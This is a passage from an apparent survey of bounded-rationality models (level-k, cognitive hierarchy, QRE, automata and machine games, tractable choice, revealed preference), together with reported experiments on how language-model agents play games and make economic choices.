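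Level-k reasoning explains such guesses by limiting how many steps players take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and in this game the theorist usually assumes a random number, which averages 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22. In general, a player at level *k* takes

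*a*(*k*) = the best reply to *a*(*k* − 1),

which here is 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The guesses approach 0 but never reach it. Finding each one takes only *k* best replies and no joint solution, so the model avoids the computational problem that QRE shares with Nash equilibrium.

A level-2 player still takes the best action given its beliefs, but its belief that everyone else stops exactly one step earlier may be wrong. A player who assumes that everyone is fully rational, and so picks 0, would do no better in a real group. If the average guess is 37, the winning guess is about 25, and the player who picked 0 loses.

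Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong made the beliefs more realistic in 2004. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player at level *k* knows that the others are spread over all the lower levels, and knows the relative size of each group, but doesn't imagine that anyone thinks as far as they do. The numbers of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution, which a single number, the average level, determines. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 suited many games. At that average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess is then 40, and the best reply is 27:

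| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |

Extra steps of reasoning matter less in the cognitive hierarchy model because even players who reason many steps ahead expect many of their opponents to reason only a few. The average guess across the population is about 33.

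Both models depend on what we assume about how level-0 players guess. If they guessed 100 instead of 50, every other guess in the level-k column would double, and an observer would infer one or two more steps of reasoning from the same guess.

### Looking a few moves ahead

When players take turns, reasoning can also stop too early in time. In the centipede game, A and B alternate, and whoever moves may take the larger share of a growing pot or pass:

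| Stage | Who moves | Taker gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | A | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | B | 128 | 32 |

If B passes at stage 6, A gets 256 and B gets 64. B gets 128 by taking at that stage, so a rational B takes. A rational A foresees this and takes at stage 5, so B takes at stage 4, and so on back to the start. A therefore takes 4 at the first stage, although both players could have had far more by continuing to pass.

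Suppose instead that each player can look only two moves ahead, and values an unfinished game at half the current pot. At stage 1, A looks ahead to stage 3, where the pot is 20, and counts 10 for each player. A prefers this to taking 4 now, and expects B to prefer it to taking 8 at stage 2, so A passes. The players pass at stages 2, 3 and 4 for the same reason. At stage 5, A can see the end of the game, realizes that B would take at stage 6, and takes 64. Both players finish better off than two rational players would.

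Planning depth alone doesn't predict behaviour, because the result depends as much on how players value unfinished games. If they assume that whoever moves at the last stage they can foresee will take, then A takes at stage 1, as a rational player would.

Theorists have also adapted QRE to such games by applying softmax choice at every stage. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) notes that the predictions of this version depend on whether players decide as they go or write a full plan beforehand. Suppose the precision is 0.1 and the game has a 1% chance of reaching stage 6. A player who has reached that stage would lose 64 by passing, and passes about once in 600 times. In a plan made in advance, the same mistake has an expected loss of only 0.64, so the player is almost as likely to plan to pass as to take.

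In two papers from 2019 and 2020, Ying Wen and colleagues built recursive reasoning into agents that learn by trial and error. In the first, each agent learns to predict how the others will react to each of its possible actions. In the second, agents have explicit levels, and a level-*k* agent learns a noisy best reply to a simulated opponent one level below. One variant replies to a mixture of lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy. In guessing games like the one above, these agents got closer to the equilibrium than learners that treated the other players as part of the environment. Guessing closer to the equilibrium helps when the opponents are learning in the same way, but it would be too low against people who guess 37.

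### How the models do on human data

Both kinds of model describe people better than Nash equilibrium does. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) compares them on twelve two-player, two-action games that Selten and Chmura had run with 108 groups of eight people over 200 rounds. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence of people's behaviour from the prediction was 0.085 for Nash equilibrium and 0.009 for logit QRE. Part of this advantage comes from fitting QRE's precision parameter to each game separately, whereas Nash equilibrium has no parameter to fit.

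In 2017, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared five models and removed this advantage by fitting them to some of the data and scoring them on the rest. The data came from ten sets of experiments in which people played each game once. The best model was quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994. Its players reason a limited number of steps, as in level-k, but give a softmax reply to the level below instead of the best reply. A variant with cognitive hierarchy beliefs did even better with fewer parameters.

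People's reasoning thus seems to be both noisy and shallow, at least in games they haven't played before. But Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the best-fitting parameter values for quantal level-k didn't match their intended meanings, so a model can predict choices well even if its "level 2" doesn't describe anyone who reasons in two steps.

### Estimates from earlier language models

The first estimates for language-model agents come from systems that have since been replaced. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collected 15 comparisons of language models with people, mostly using GPT-4 and its predecessors. The models tended to be more generous and cooperative than people, or closer to equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In guessing games, language models' guesses averaged around 18, between level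 2 and level 3.

*CHBench* (2025) fitted level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices, using four levels. Other researchers repeated a set of two-player guessing games and estimated a reasoning depth of about three for language models trained to reason, compared with less than two for people.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimates precision for GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 agents that sorted themselves into teams. A team's value depended on its members' skills, with a deduction for coordination. The paper estimates the difference in value below which each model's choices became almost random, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3, and uses the reciprocals, 6.7 and 4.5, as precisions. The conversion is rough, because a softmax chooser with a precision of 6.7 would pick the better of two teams that differ by 0.15 about 73% of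 the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

The outcome also depended heavily on the prompt. The share of episodes that ended with no agent wanting to change teams was 42% with a standard prompt, 58% with an instruction to reason step by step, and 73% with a prompt that led the agents through a fixed procedure for comparing teams. Using a single precision for GPT-4 would hide this variation.

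Teo tested whether the level changes during play, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player always earns the most by contributing nothing. People begin by contributing about half their tokens, then contribute less as they see what others do. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and the models did not cut them in a known final round. Teo concludes that the models' level depends on model size and the type of game but stays fixed during play. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the finding may not hold for larger ones.

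### Current models in matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six recent models a game almost identical to the one in the worked example above. Row receives *k* base prizes for matching on Top, two for matching on Bottom and one otherwise. Column receives two base prizes for a mismatch and one for a match. If the base prize is the unit of utility, the logit QRE equations at *k* = 10 are the same as in the example. Foster used *k* = 2, 4 and 8, with hypothetical base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

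At *k* = 8, the Nash prediction is that players choose Top 50% of the time. The six models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned before answering, and people chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt.

Logit QRE predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. With the same precision for both players, it predicts that Row plays Top at most about 85% of the time at *k* = 8. Allowing Row and Column different precisions removes that limit but adds a second adjustable parameter. Logit QRE also overstates the effect of the stakes. If players have a fixed precision per dollar and play Top 85% of the time with a base prize of $10, it predicts that they play Top 58% of the time with a base prize of $100. In the experiment, a tenfold increase changed each model's average by at most 4.4 percentage points.

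Level-k fits Row's choices better. A level-1 player expects its opponent to choose at random. A level-1 Row therefore always plays Top, but a level-1 Column is indifferent, so something irrelevant may determine its choice. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, picked whichever action was listed first in 95.5% of its replies as Column. A level-2 Column expects Row to play Top and so plays Right, as Gemini 3.8 Flash almost always did, even when it had a random number generator available.

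However, the models did not reach these choices by level-k reasoning. Foster read 48 replies in which Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned about the game, and in every one the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities before arguing for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to pick something. The models found the solution to this textbook game and did not follow it, which also counts against one explanation Teo offers for why models play closer to equilibrium than people do, namely that they recall textbook solutions from their training data.

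Playing Top can be the better choice for Row. GPT-6 Luna played Left 23% of the time as Column, and against such an opponent Top is worth about 0.85 base prizes more than Bottom. Playing Left is more clearly a mistake, because Right is worth about 0.9 base prizes more to Column if Row plays Top 95% of the time. But if Row always plays Top, an opponent that notices can play Right every time.

Averages can also make play look like an equilibrium when it isn't. At *k* = 2 the game is symmetric, and the equilibrium is to play each action half the time. Gemma 4 played each action almost exactly half the time overall, but only because it chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies and Foster had listed each action first equally often. At the higher values of *k*, it gave the same answer all 40 times for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. Softmax choice describes a player whose answers vary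 when the same question is repeated, but most of the variation here came from the wording and order of the questions.

### What more reasoning changes

In matching pennies, reasoning made the models choose one action more consistently but did not bring their play closer to equilibrium. With a base prize of $100 and *k* = 8, Qwen3.8 played Top 67% of the time when it answered immediately and at least 95% of the time when it reasoned. Foster also gave the models a simpler task, in which they had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities such as 1/3 and 2/3. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points because it chose the more likely letter every time.

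A random number generator helped more than reasoning did. With one, all six models came close to the stated probabilities. In matching pennies, Haiku and Luna used it in most decisions, and Foster could no longer find a way for an opponent to profit from their play. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the higher values of *k*. An opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemma and three other models.

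More steps of reasoning do help when a model knows how many steps the situation requires. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four LLMs at reasoning depths from 1 to 10. They first had to find games in which each level leads to a different action, because in many games different levels lead to the same one. For instance, when two players divide a set of items, a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player then claims the same items as the level-0 player.

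In one of their games, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, and each higher level asks for 2 less, reaching 50 at level 10. The other games were an all-pay auction (in which losers also pay their bids), a demand game over a sum of 20, and a game with five players arranged in a ring.

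The researchers either described the opponent's level to the model or let it look at 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table gives the range of accuracy over the four models:

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | under 3% |

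Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores in the first column, mostly because it stopped one level short when the opponent was described as deep. Its individual best replies were usually correct. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from past choices, they sometimes reasoned too far. Against an opponent that did not reason at all, one best reply was enough, but the models typically went several steps further.

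These models can reason to depth 10, far beyond the two or three levels that earlier studies estimated, but the depth they use depends on the game and on the information they have about the opponent. The past choices in the table came from fairly consistent opponents, and accuracy fell when Zhang and Sarkar made the opponents noisier.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that a model's architecture limits how many reasoning steps it can carry out reliably, and estimates the limit at between 19 and 31 steps for twelve architectures. These are steps of computation, not levels of strategic thought. One level may take many steps if the model has to compare every possible reply, or very few if it recognizes the pattern.

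### Whether one number carries over

Zhao and colleagues also had six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, play Selten and Chmura's twelve games, and asked them for a single letter with no explanation. Logit QRE fitted the models far worse than it fitted people, with an average divergence of 0.243 compared with 0.009, even though the researchers again chose the best precision for each game and pair of models. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since 200 plays per pair would add only about 0.008. Experience may explain some of it, because the people had 200 rounds to adjust to each other, while the models decided once with no history.

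The researchers proposed a more flexible model that lets the players' choices be correlated and gives each action its own tolerance for error. This model cut the divergence by 57% for people but by only 3% for pairs of AI models. Its better fit to people is not surprising, because in these games it has four adjustable parameters and the outcomes have only three free probabilities.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated precision for the same models in two games. The first was a bluffing game in which each player holds a number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and may challenge the opponent's claim. Precision for the five models with usable data ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the second game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimate was practically zero for every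 model with usable data.

A precision of zero means that the fitted model predicts cooperation half the time, but the language models cooperated about 90% of the time. By the researchers' measure of utility, defecting was better in most rounds. Softmax choice can't give the worse of two actions more than half the probability, so a precision of zero came closest to the observed behavior. The utility measure may understate how much long-term cooperation mattered in the language models' choices, in which case the estimate reflects a wrong utility function instead of random choice.

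Even in the bluffing game, QRE predicted new choices no better than the assumption that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate. QRE's precision estimates also depend on the units of the payoffs and on the sampling temperature.

Missing answers can distort such estimates. In an earlier version of the study, Kimi K2 often used up its token limit before giving an answer in the prisoner's dilemma, and the software recorded each missing answer, 78% of the total, as a defection. From these data, that version reported a precision of 1.10 for Kimi and described the model as a shrewd defector. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate.

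They also rewrote the bluffing game's instructions twice without changing the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% of low numbers under all three versions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% under the original instructions and on at least 65% under each rewrite. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the rewrites made the range of permitted claims more prominent, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

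## Models that limit the agent's program

Another group of models specifies which programs an agent can run, without adding noise or fixing the number of reasoning steps. As with bounded optimality, the theorist then works out which program does best, which in a game depends on the programs the other players run. Any deviation from rational choice should follow from the limits on the programs.

### Counting rounds in the prisoner's dilemma

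Abraham Neyman began this line of work in 1985 with finite automata, which are programs with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the opponent's last move. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states, one to cooperate and one to defect.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

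| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| Defect | 5 | −3 |

In a single round, defecting always yields 2 more than cooperating. If both players know that the game lasts 100 rounds, rational players defect throughout, by the same backward reasoning as in the centipede game. Each ends with −300, although each would have received 300 if both had cooperated throughout.

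Now suppose that each player must use an automaton with at least 2 but fewer than 100 states, and that the opponent plays tit for tat. Defecting once and then cooperating again gains 2 in that round but loses 8 in the next, when the player gets −5 instead of 3. Continuing to defect loses 6 in every further round. Only defecting in the last round increases the player's total payoff, because the opponent can't respond to it. The best reply to tit for tat is therefore to cooperate 99 times and then defect.

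In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, no automaton with fewer than 100 states can cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the last. While both players cooperate, the automaton receives the same input every round, so its next state depends only on its current one. It must enter some state twice within 100 rounds, after which it repeats the same cycle. If its first 99 actions are all to cooperate, so is the 100th. An automaton that defects in the last round must therefore also defect earlier, and the earlier defection loses it more than it gains. Tit for tat is then a best reply to itself among automata with fewer than 100 states, so two players limited to such automata can sustain cooperation that fully rational players cannot.

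Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that players can cooperate in equilibrium even when they have many more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states is not exponential in the number of rounds. In these equilibria, the players act at random for a while and must remember what happened, which uses up the states they would need to count the rounds. Halpern and Pass consider such strategies too complicated to explain why people cooperate.

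### When each state has a cost

In 1986 the economist Ariel Rubinstein (not the Rubinstein who proved the lower bound for approximate equilibria) replaced the limit on states with a small penalty for each state. The game no longer has a last round, and players care about their long-run average payoff. Tit for tat is not an equilibrium in this model, because players drop any state that the game never reaches. If both play tit for tat, neither ever uses the state that defects, so each can avoid the penalty for it by switching to a one-state automaton that always cooperates. Two such automata are not in equilibrium either, because the best reply to one is to defect every time.

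Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein worked out in 1988 which outcomes remain possible. Players can still cooperate in the long run if they use the following two-state automaton:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Defect | 2 if the opponent defected, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 2 if the opponent cooperated, otherwise 1 |

When two such automata play each other, they defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, for a long-run average payoff of 3 each. A player who uses one fewer state does worse. An automaton that always cooperates keeps the opponent in state 1 and gets −5 every round, while one that always defects gets alternating payoffs of −3 and 5, for an average of 1.

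The model thus predicts a deviation, an opening round of mutual defection that looks pointless. This assumes that players choose their programs only once, at the start. If they could switch later, each would drop state 1 after the first round.

### Paying for computation

In the machine games of Halpern and Pass, players may choose any program, and utility depends on the computation as well as on the outcome. Player *i*'s utility has the form

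u*ᵢ*(*t*, *a*, *c*),

where *t* is the players' private information, *a* is their actions, and *c* is the complexity of each program on the input it received. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or a combination of these.

In a one-player example, the player sees a large odd number and can guess whether it is prime. A correct guess earns $2, a wrong guess loses $1,000, and declining to guess earns $1. A rational agent always works out the answer. A player who pays for computation declines if finding the answer costs more than $1, even though primality testing takes only polynomial time.

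Penalties of this kind can leave a game without an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player makes each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomizes. If both players randomize, each averages 0 − 2 = −2. A player who switches to always playing rock averages 0 − 1 = −1. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much as any mixture and has a smaller penalty, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

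The game still has no exact equilibrium if only a limited amount of computing time is free. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and programs randomize by flipping fair coins. After *T* flips, the probability of each move is a multiple of 1/2^*T*, which is never exactly 1/3. But a program can come very close by flipping two coins at a time. It plays rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and flips again on two tails. If it gives up after 10,000 flips and plays rock, its probabilities are off by less than 1/2^10,000, so the game has an approximate equilibrium with negligible error.

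Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomizing does not count as computation. When a program picks another program at random and runs it, only the computation of the program it runs can count against it. The proof also requires a finite set of deterministic programs to mix, finitely many possible inputs, and computable probabilities and utilities. Each program can then be treated as an action in an ordinary game, so Nash's theorem applies, and the proof shows that a program can carry out the necessary mixture. The assumption about randomizing may not hold for a language-model agent, which may have to call a random number generator as a separate tool. In Foster's matching pennies experiment, Gemma 4 rarely did so.

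### Cooperation when memory has a price

Machine games also explain cooperation in a fixed number of rounds *N* more simply than Neyman's model does. Suppose each program sees the opponent's last move without using memory, so tit for tat needs no memory. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires keeping track of the round number. If players multiply the payoff in round *m* by δ^*m*, the final defection gains 2 × δ^*N*. With δ = 0.9, that is 0.24 in a game of 20 rounds and 0.01 in a game of 50. If using memory lowers a player's payoff by more than this gain, the player does better to keep cooperating.

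A program without memory could defect at random, but it can't save its defections for the last round. Halpern and Pass show that it loses on average by defecting at random if δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds. They suggest testing the explanation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If behaviour changes, keeping track of the round probably took effort.

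The three models disagree about the same pair of strategies:

| Model | Limit on programs | Is it an equilibrium for both to play tit for tat? |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman | Fewer states than rounds | Yes |
| Rubinstein | A small cost for every state, with no last round | No, because players drop the state that defects |
| Halpern and Pass | A price for memory, with the opponent's last move visible for free | Yes, if the game is long enough |

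The freedom to choose costs is a problem here too. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any computable strategy becomes an equilibrium if the modeler assigns high enough costs to the alternatives. They reply that people do stay with strategies they know to be suboptimal, because switching takes effort.

These models also leave out the computation players need to find the best program. The search is easy against a known automaton with few states, since it amounts to planning with a visible state, but it may be impossible against more general programs. Rust reports John Nachbar's 1993 proof that finding a best reply is incomputable in infinitely repeated games where players care enough about the future.

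### Why the best bundle can be hard to find

A single agent may also face many decisions whose outcomes matter together. Suppose an investor values a total income *y* at √*y*, and a coin flip determines what two assets pay. Each asset comes in two versions, one that pays 100 on heads and one that pays 100 on tails. Buying the heads version of one asset and the tails version of the other guarantees 100, for a utility of 10. Buying two heads versions pays 200 or nothing, for an average utility of 7.1. An investor who considers each asset on its own sees no difference between the versions and may fail to hedge.

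With 100 such assets there are 2¹⁰⁰ bundles, although a list of the options has only 200 entries. A reduction shows that choosing among such bundles can be hard. For example, suppose a hospital must choose one of two routes for each supplier of a medicine, and wants to maximize the chance that at least one shipment arrives. There are 1,000 equally likely weather conditions, and under each one exactly two combinations of supplier and route get through, such as supplier A by road and supplier B by sea.

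Each supplier corresponds to a variable, its two routes correspond to the values "true" and "false", and each weather condition corresponds to a clause with two variables. The best routes satisfy as many clauses as possible, and finding them is NP-hard.

### Consistent and tractable choice

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that this difficulty is very general. In its model, an agent picks one lottery from a separate list for each of *n* goods. The agent's choices are rational if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, even if the agent's designer intended a different one. They are tractable if a program can make them in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. They are symmetric if the goods are interchangeable, as income from different assets is.

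If P differs from NP, choices can have all three properties only if the utility function is additively separable:

u(*x*) = u₁(*x*₁) + u₂(*x*₂) + … + u*ₙ*(*xₙ*)

The proof has to cover every other symmetric utility function. Each of them has two values *a* and *b* for which

u(*a*, *a*, …) + u(*b*, *b*, …) ≠ u(*a*, *b*, …) + u(*b*, *a*, …),

with the amounts of the remaining goods held fixed. The gap means that the value of one good depends on how much of another the agent gets. Camara uses it to build lists of lotteries that encode one of two NP-hard problems, satisfying as many or as few clauses of a formula as possible.

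An agent with a separable utility function can choose each good as though it were the only one. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing and have often observed it in people. In Camara's model it follows from limits on computation, without any assumption about psychology. The utility of total income is separable only if it is linear, so an investor who cares only about total income, like the one above, can be consistent and tractable only by ignoring risk.

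If the goods are not interchangeable, the agent can feasibly optimize a wider range of preferences, including some in which the value of one good depends on another. Suppose a person must choose one of 5 cities to live in and one of 10 options for each of 100 products. The value of snow boots or petrol depends on the city, but not on the other products. The person can find the best option for each product in each city and then compare the cities. This takes about 5,000 evaluations, even though there are 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

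Camara generalizes this with a network that links two goods whenever the value of one depends on the amount of the other. Deleting goods from the network and merging linked ones can produce groups in which every pair is linked. If the size of the largest such group grows no faster than log *n*, a program that knows the network in advance can find the best bundle in polynomial time. In the cities example, the size stays at 2 however many products there are.

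Camara also proved the converse, that faster growth makes the problem intractable, but the proof assumes a version of the exponential-time hypothesis that covers even programs given short hints prepared in advance for each input size. The algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in October 2026 refute this version too, since they need no hints, so the proof no longer establishes the converse.

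A weaker converse still holds if no polynomial-time program with such hints can solve NP-complete problems. In that case, utility functions for which the group grows like a power of *n*, such as √*n*, are intractable. It is not known whether utility functions are tractable when the group's growth falls between log *n* and a power of *n*. The theorem about interchangeable goods is unaffected because its only assumption is that P differs from NP.

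### When consistency makes an agent worse off

The hospital's objective is not separable, so no program for it can be both fast and always optimal. The hospital could instead take the suppliers one at a time and pick, for each, the route that gets through under the most conditions not yet covered. This gives at least half the best possible chance of a delivery.

Such methods violate the axioms behind expected utility. For example, a tiny change in one probability can flip an early choice, which can then flip many later ones. Camara proved that, under the same assumption about hints, such violations are unavoidable for many objectives. Tractable choices that maximize the expected value of *any* continuous utility function achieve almost none of the best possible payoff on some lists of options. So an observer who notices that an agent is inconsistent can't conclude that it would do better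 by being consistent.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara responds to the common objection that these results concern the worst case. The example is an agent whose program takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. If the agent gives up after a minute and picks something acceptable, its behavior is tractable and it chooses optimally 99% of the time. But it isn't rational in the strict sense, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the definition of rationality is too rigid, not that worst-case analysis is wrong.

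This reply also weakens the prediction. The theorem implies that an agent must evaluate its decisions narrowly only if its choices are perfectly consistent, and the agent in Camara's example can account for most hedges.

### What a record of purchases can reveal

*A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) proves that if some utility function explains a consumer's purchases, then a utility function that a program can maximize in polynomial time also explains them. Computational limits therefore have no observable consequences for the standard theory of the consumer.

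A small example shows how this can happen. An agent buys computing time and storage in two months:

| | Price of computing | Price of storage | Computing bought | Storage bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Month 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In each month, the other month's bundle would have cost 9, so the agent never turned down a bundle that it later preferred. The function

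u(*x*, *y*) = the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*

explains both purchases. In month 1, no affordable bundle has *x* + 2*y* above 6, so none is worth more than 6, and the agent's bundle is worth exactly 6. The same reasoning works for month 2. The agent's real preferences may be far more complicated, but two purchases can't show this.

Longer records require more terms. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a function of this kind fits every consistent record when goods come in any quantity, and a linear program can maximize it.

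The two results are compatible because they concern different evidence. Echenique and colleagues explain a finite record of choices, which many utility functions can fit. Camara assumes that the agent chooses from every possible list of options, including every pair of lotteries, and these choices determine the utility function up to its scale. Camara also notes that a fast program could store the best answers for any finite set of problems. Tractability therefore limits how choices vary across all possible problems, but not what an agent does in a particular one.

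Redescribing preferences does not remove every kind of hardness, such as the difficulty of interpreting a signal in Liu's model.

*Testing for separability is hard* (2014) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a record of purchases is consistent with a consumer who evaluates one group of goods independently of the rest. The problem is hard even with nine goods. This kind of separability is looser than Camara's.

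### Choosing a machine for an AI agent

These models make more specific predictions than a general appeal to limited computing power, but the predictions depend on the assumed machine, as tit for tat shows. Camara avoids this dependence by ruling out only what no polynomial-time program can do, but the theorem therefore can't be used to predict how many assets it takes before a particular agent starts to miss hedges.

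We learn little about a language-model agent by counting its states. If its state is the text it has read, then with 1,000 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, while counting the rounds of a 100-round game requires only 100. The agent can also often read the round number in its transcript, so an inability to count rounds is a poor explanation for its cooperation. The Qwen models in Teo's public goods game did not cut their contributions even when they knew they were in the final round.

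Counting steps is also crude, because training can make two networks of the same size behave differently even when they take the same number of steps. A network may also be capable of running a good program that training did not produce. In Foster's matching pennies experiment, some models worked out the equilibrium and then reasoned their way to a different choice. A limit on computation alone doesn't explain this, because they had already done the difficult part.

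A more suitable limit might come from measurements such as Guo's estimates of how many reasoning steps a model can carry out reliably. A theorist could then derive what the best program within that limit would do in a given task. Liu's 2026 theorems extend tractable choice to the interpretation of signals, but they cover all polynomial-time programs, not only those that a trained network can run.

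## Biases measured in language-model agents

Limited computation is only one possible cause of a trained network's errors, because training may not find the best program the network could run. Language models learn from human text and from people's ratings of their answers, and they may pick up habits that have little to do with how much they can compute. Errors caused by limited computation should become more common as problems grow and less common when the agent reasons for longer. Errors caused by habit should appear even in problems that need almost no calculation, and they should change with the wording of the question. These patterns are easiest to look for in choices that an agent makes alone, where the best choice doesn't depend on other players' mistakes.

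### Do the choices fit any utility function?

An observer who doesn't know an agent's preferences can't judge a single purchase. Revealed-preference tests get around this by checking whether any utility function at all could explain a set of purchases. The purchases of computing time and storage in the previous section pass this test. Suppose the agent instead buys these amounts on two days:

| | Price of computing | Price of storage | Computing bought | Storage bought | Total spent | Cost of the other day's bundle |
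|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

On day 1 the agent could have bought the day 2 bundle for less, so it seems to prefer the day 1 bundle. But on day 2 it bought the day 2 bundle, even though the day 1 bundle cost less. No utility function that rises with both quantities can explain both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer ones in which an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. By Afriat's theorem, any record that satisfies GARP can be explained by some utility function.

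The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. Every day's budget is multiplied by a factor *e*, and a bundle counts as rejected only if it still fits within the reduced budget. The index is the value of *e* at which the last contradiction disappears as *e* falls from 1. In the example it is 0.9, because below that the day 2 bundle no longer fits within the day 1 budget.

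Economists often read an index of 0.9 as a waste of up to 10% of the budget. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that this kind of reading is disputed. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, cite evidence that the index depends heavily on the test's design. A high score also doesn't require careful choice. An agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods scores a perfect 1 even if it never compares bundles, because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities.

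### From GPT-3.5 to later models

The first such test of a language model made it look more rational than people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods in 25 tasks with different prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to people in the United States. They then changed the format for GPT-3.5. In one variation they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. In another, they listed 11 possible bundles to choose from. The table gives the average index:

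| | Risk | Now or later | Self or stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, points per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, listed bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The new formats lowered people's scores too, but by less. Since neither variation made the problem much larger, the drop seems to come more from a habit than from a limit on computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things, and that GPT-3.5 defaults to them when the format is unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always split its points evenly would score 1. The habit lowers the score only if the model follows it on some tasks but not others.

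Later models did better, and mainly the small ones showed weaknesses. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and stranger tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 and 0.968. Putting all 25 tasks in one prompt lowered the scores of the two small models, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but not those of the two large ones. Limited computation would explain this, since the models had to keep track of more at once. But listing the options also lowered the small models' scores, as it had for GPT-3.5.

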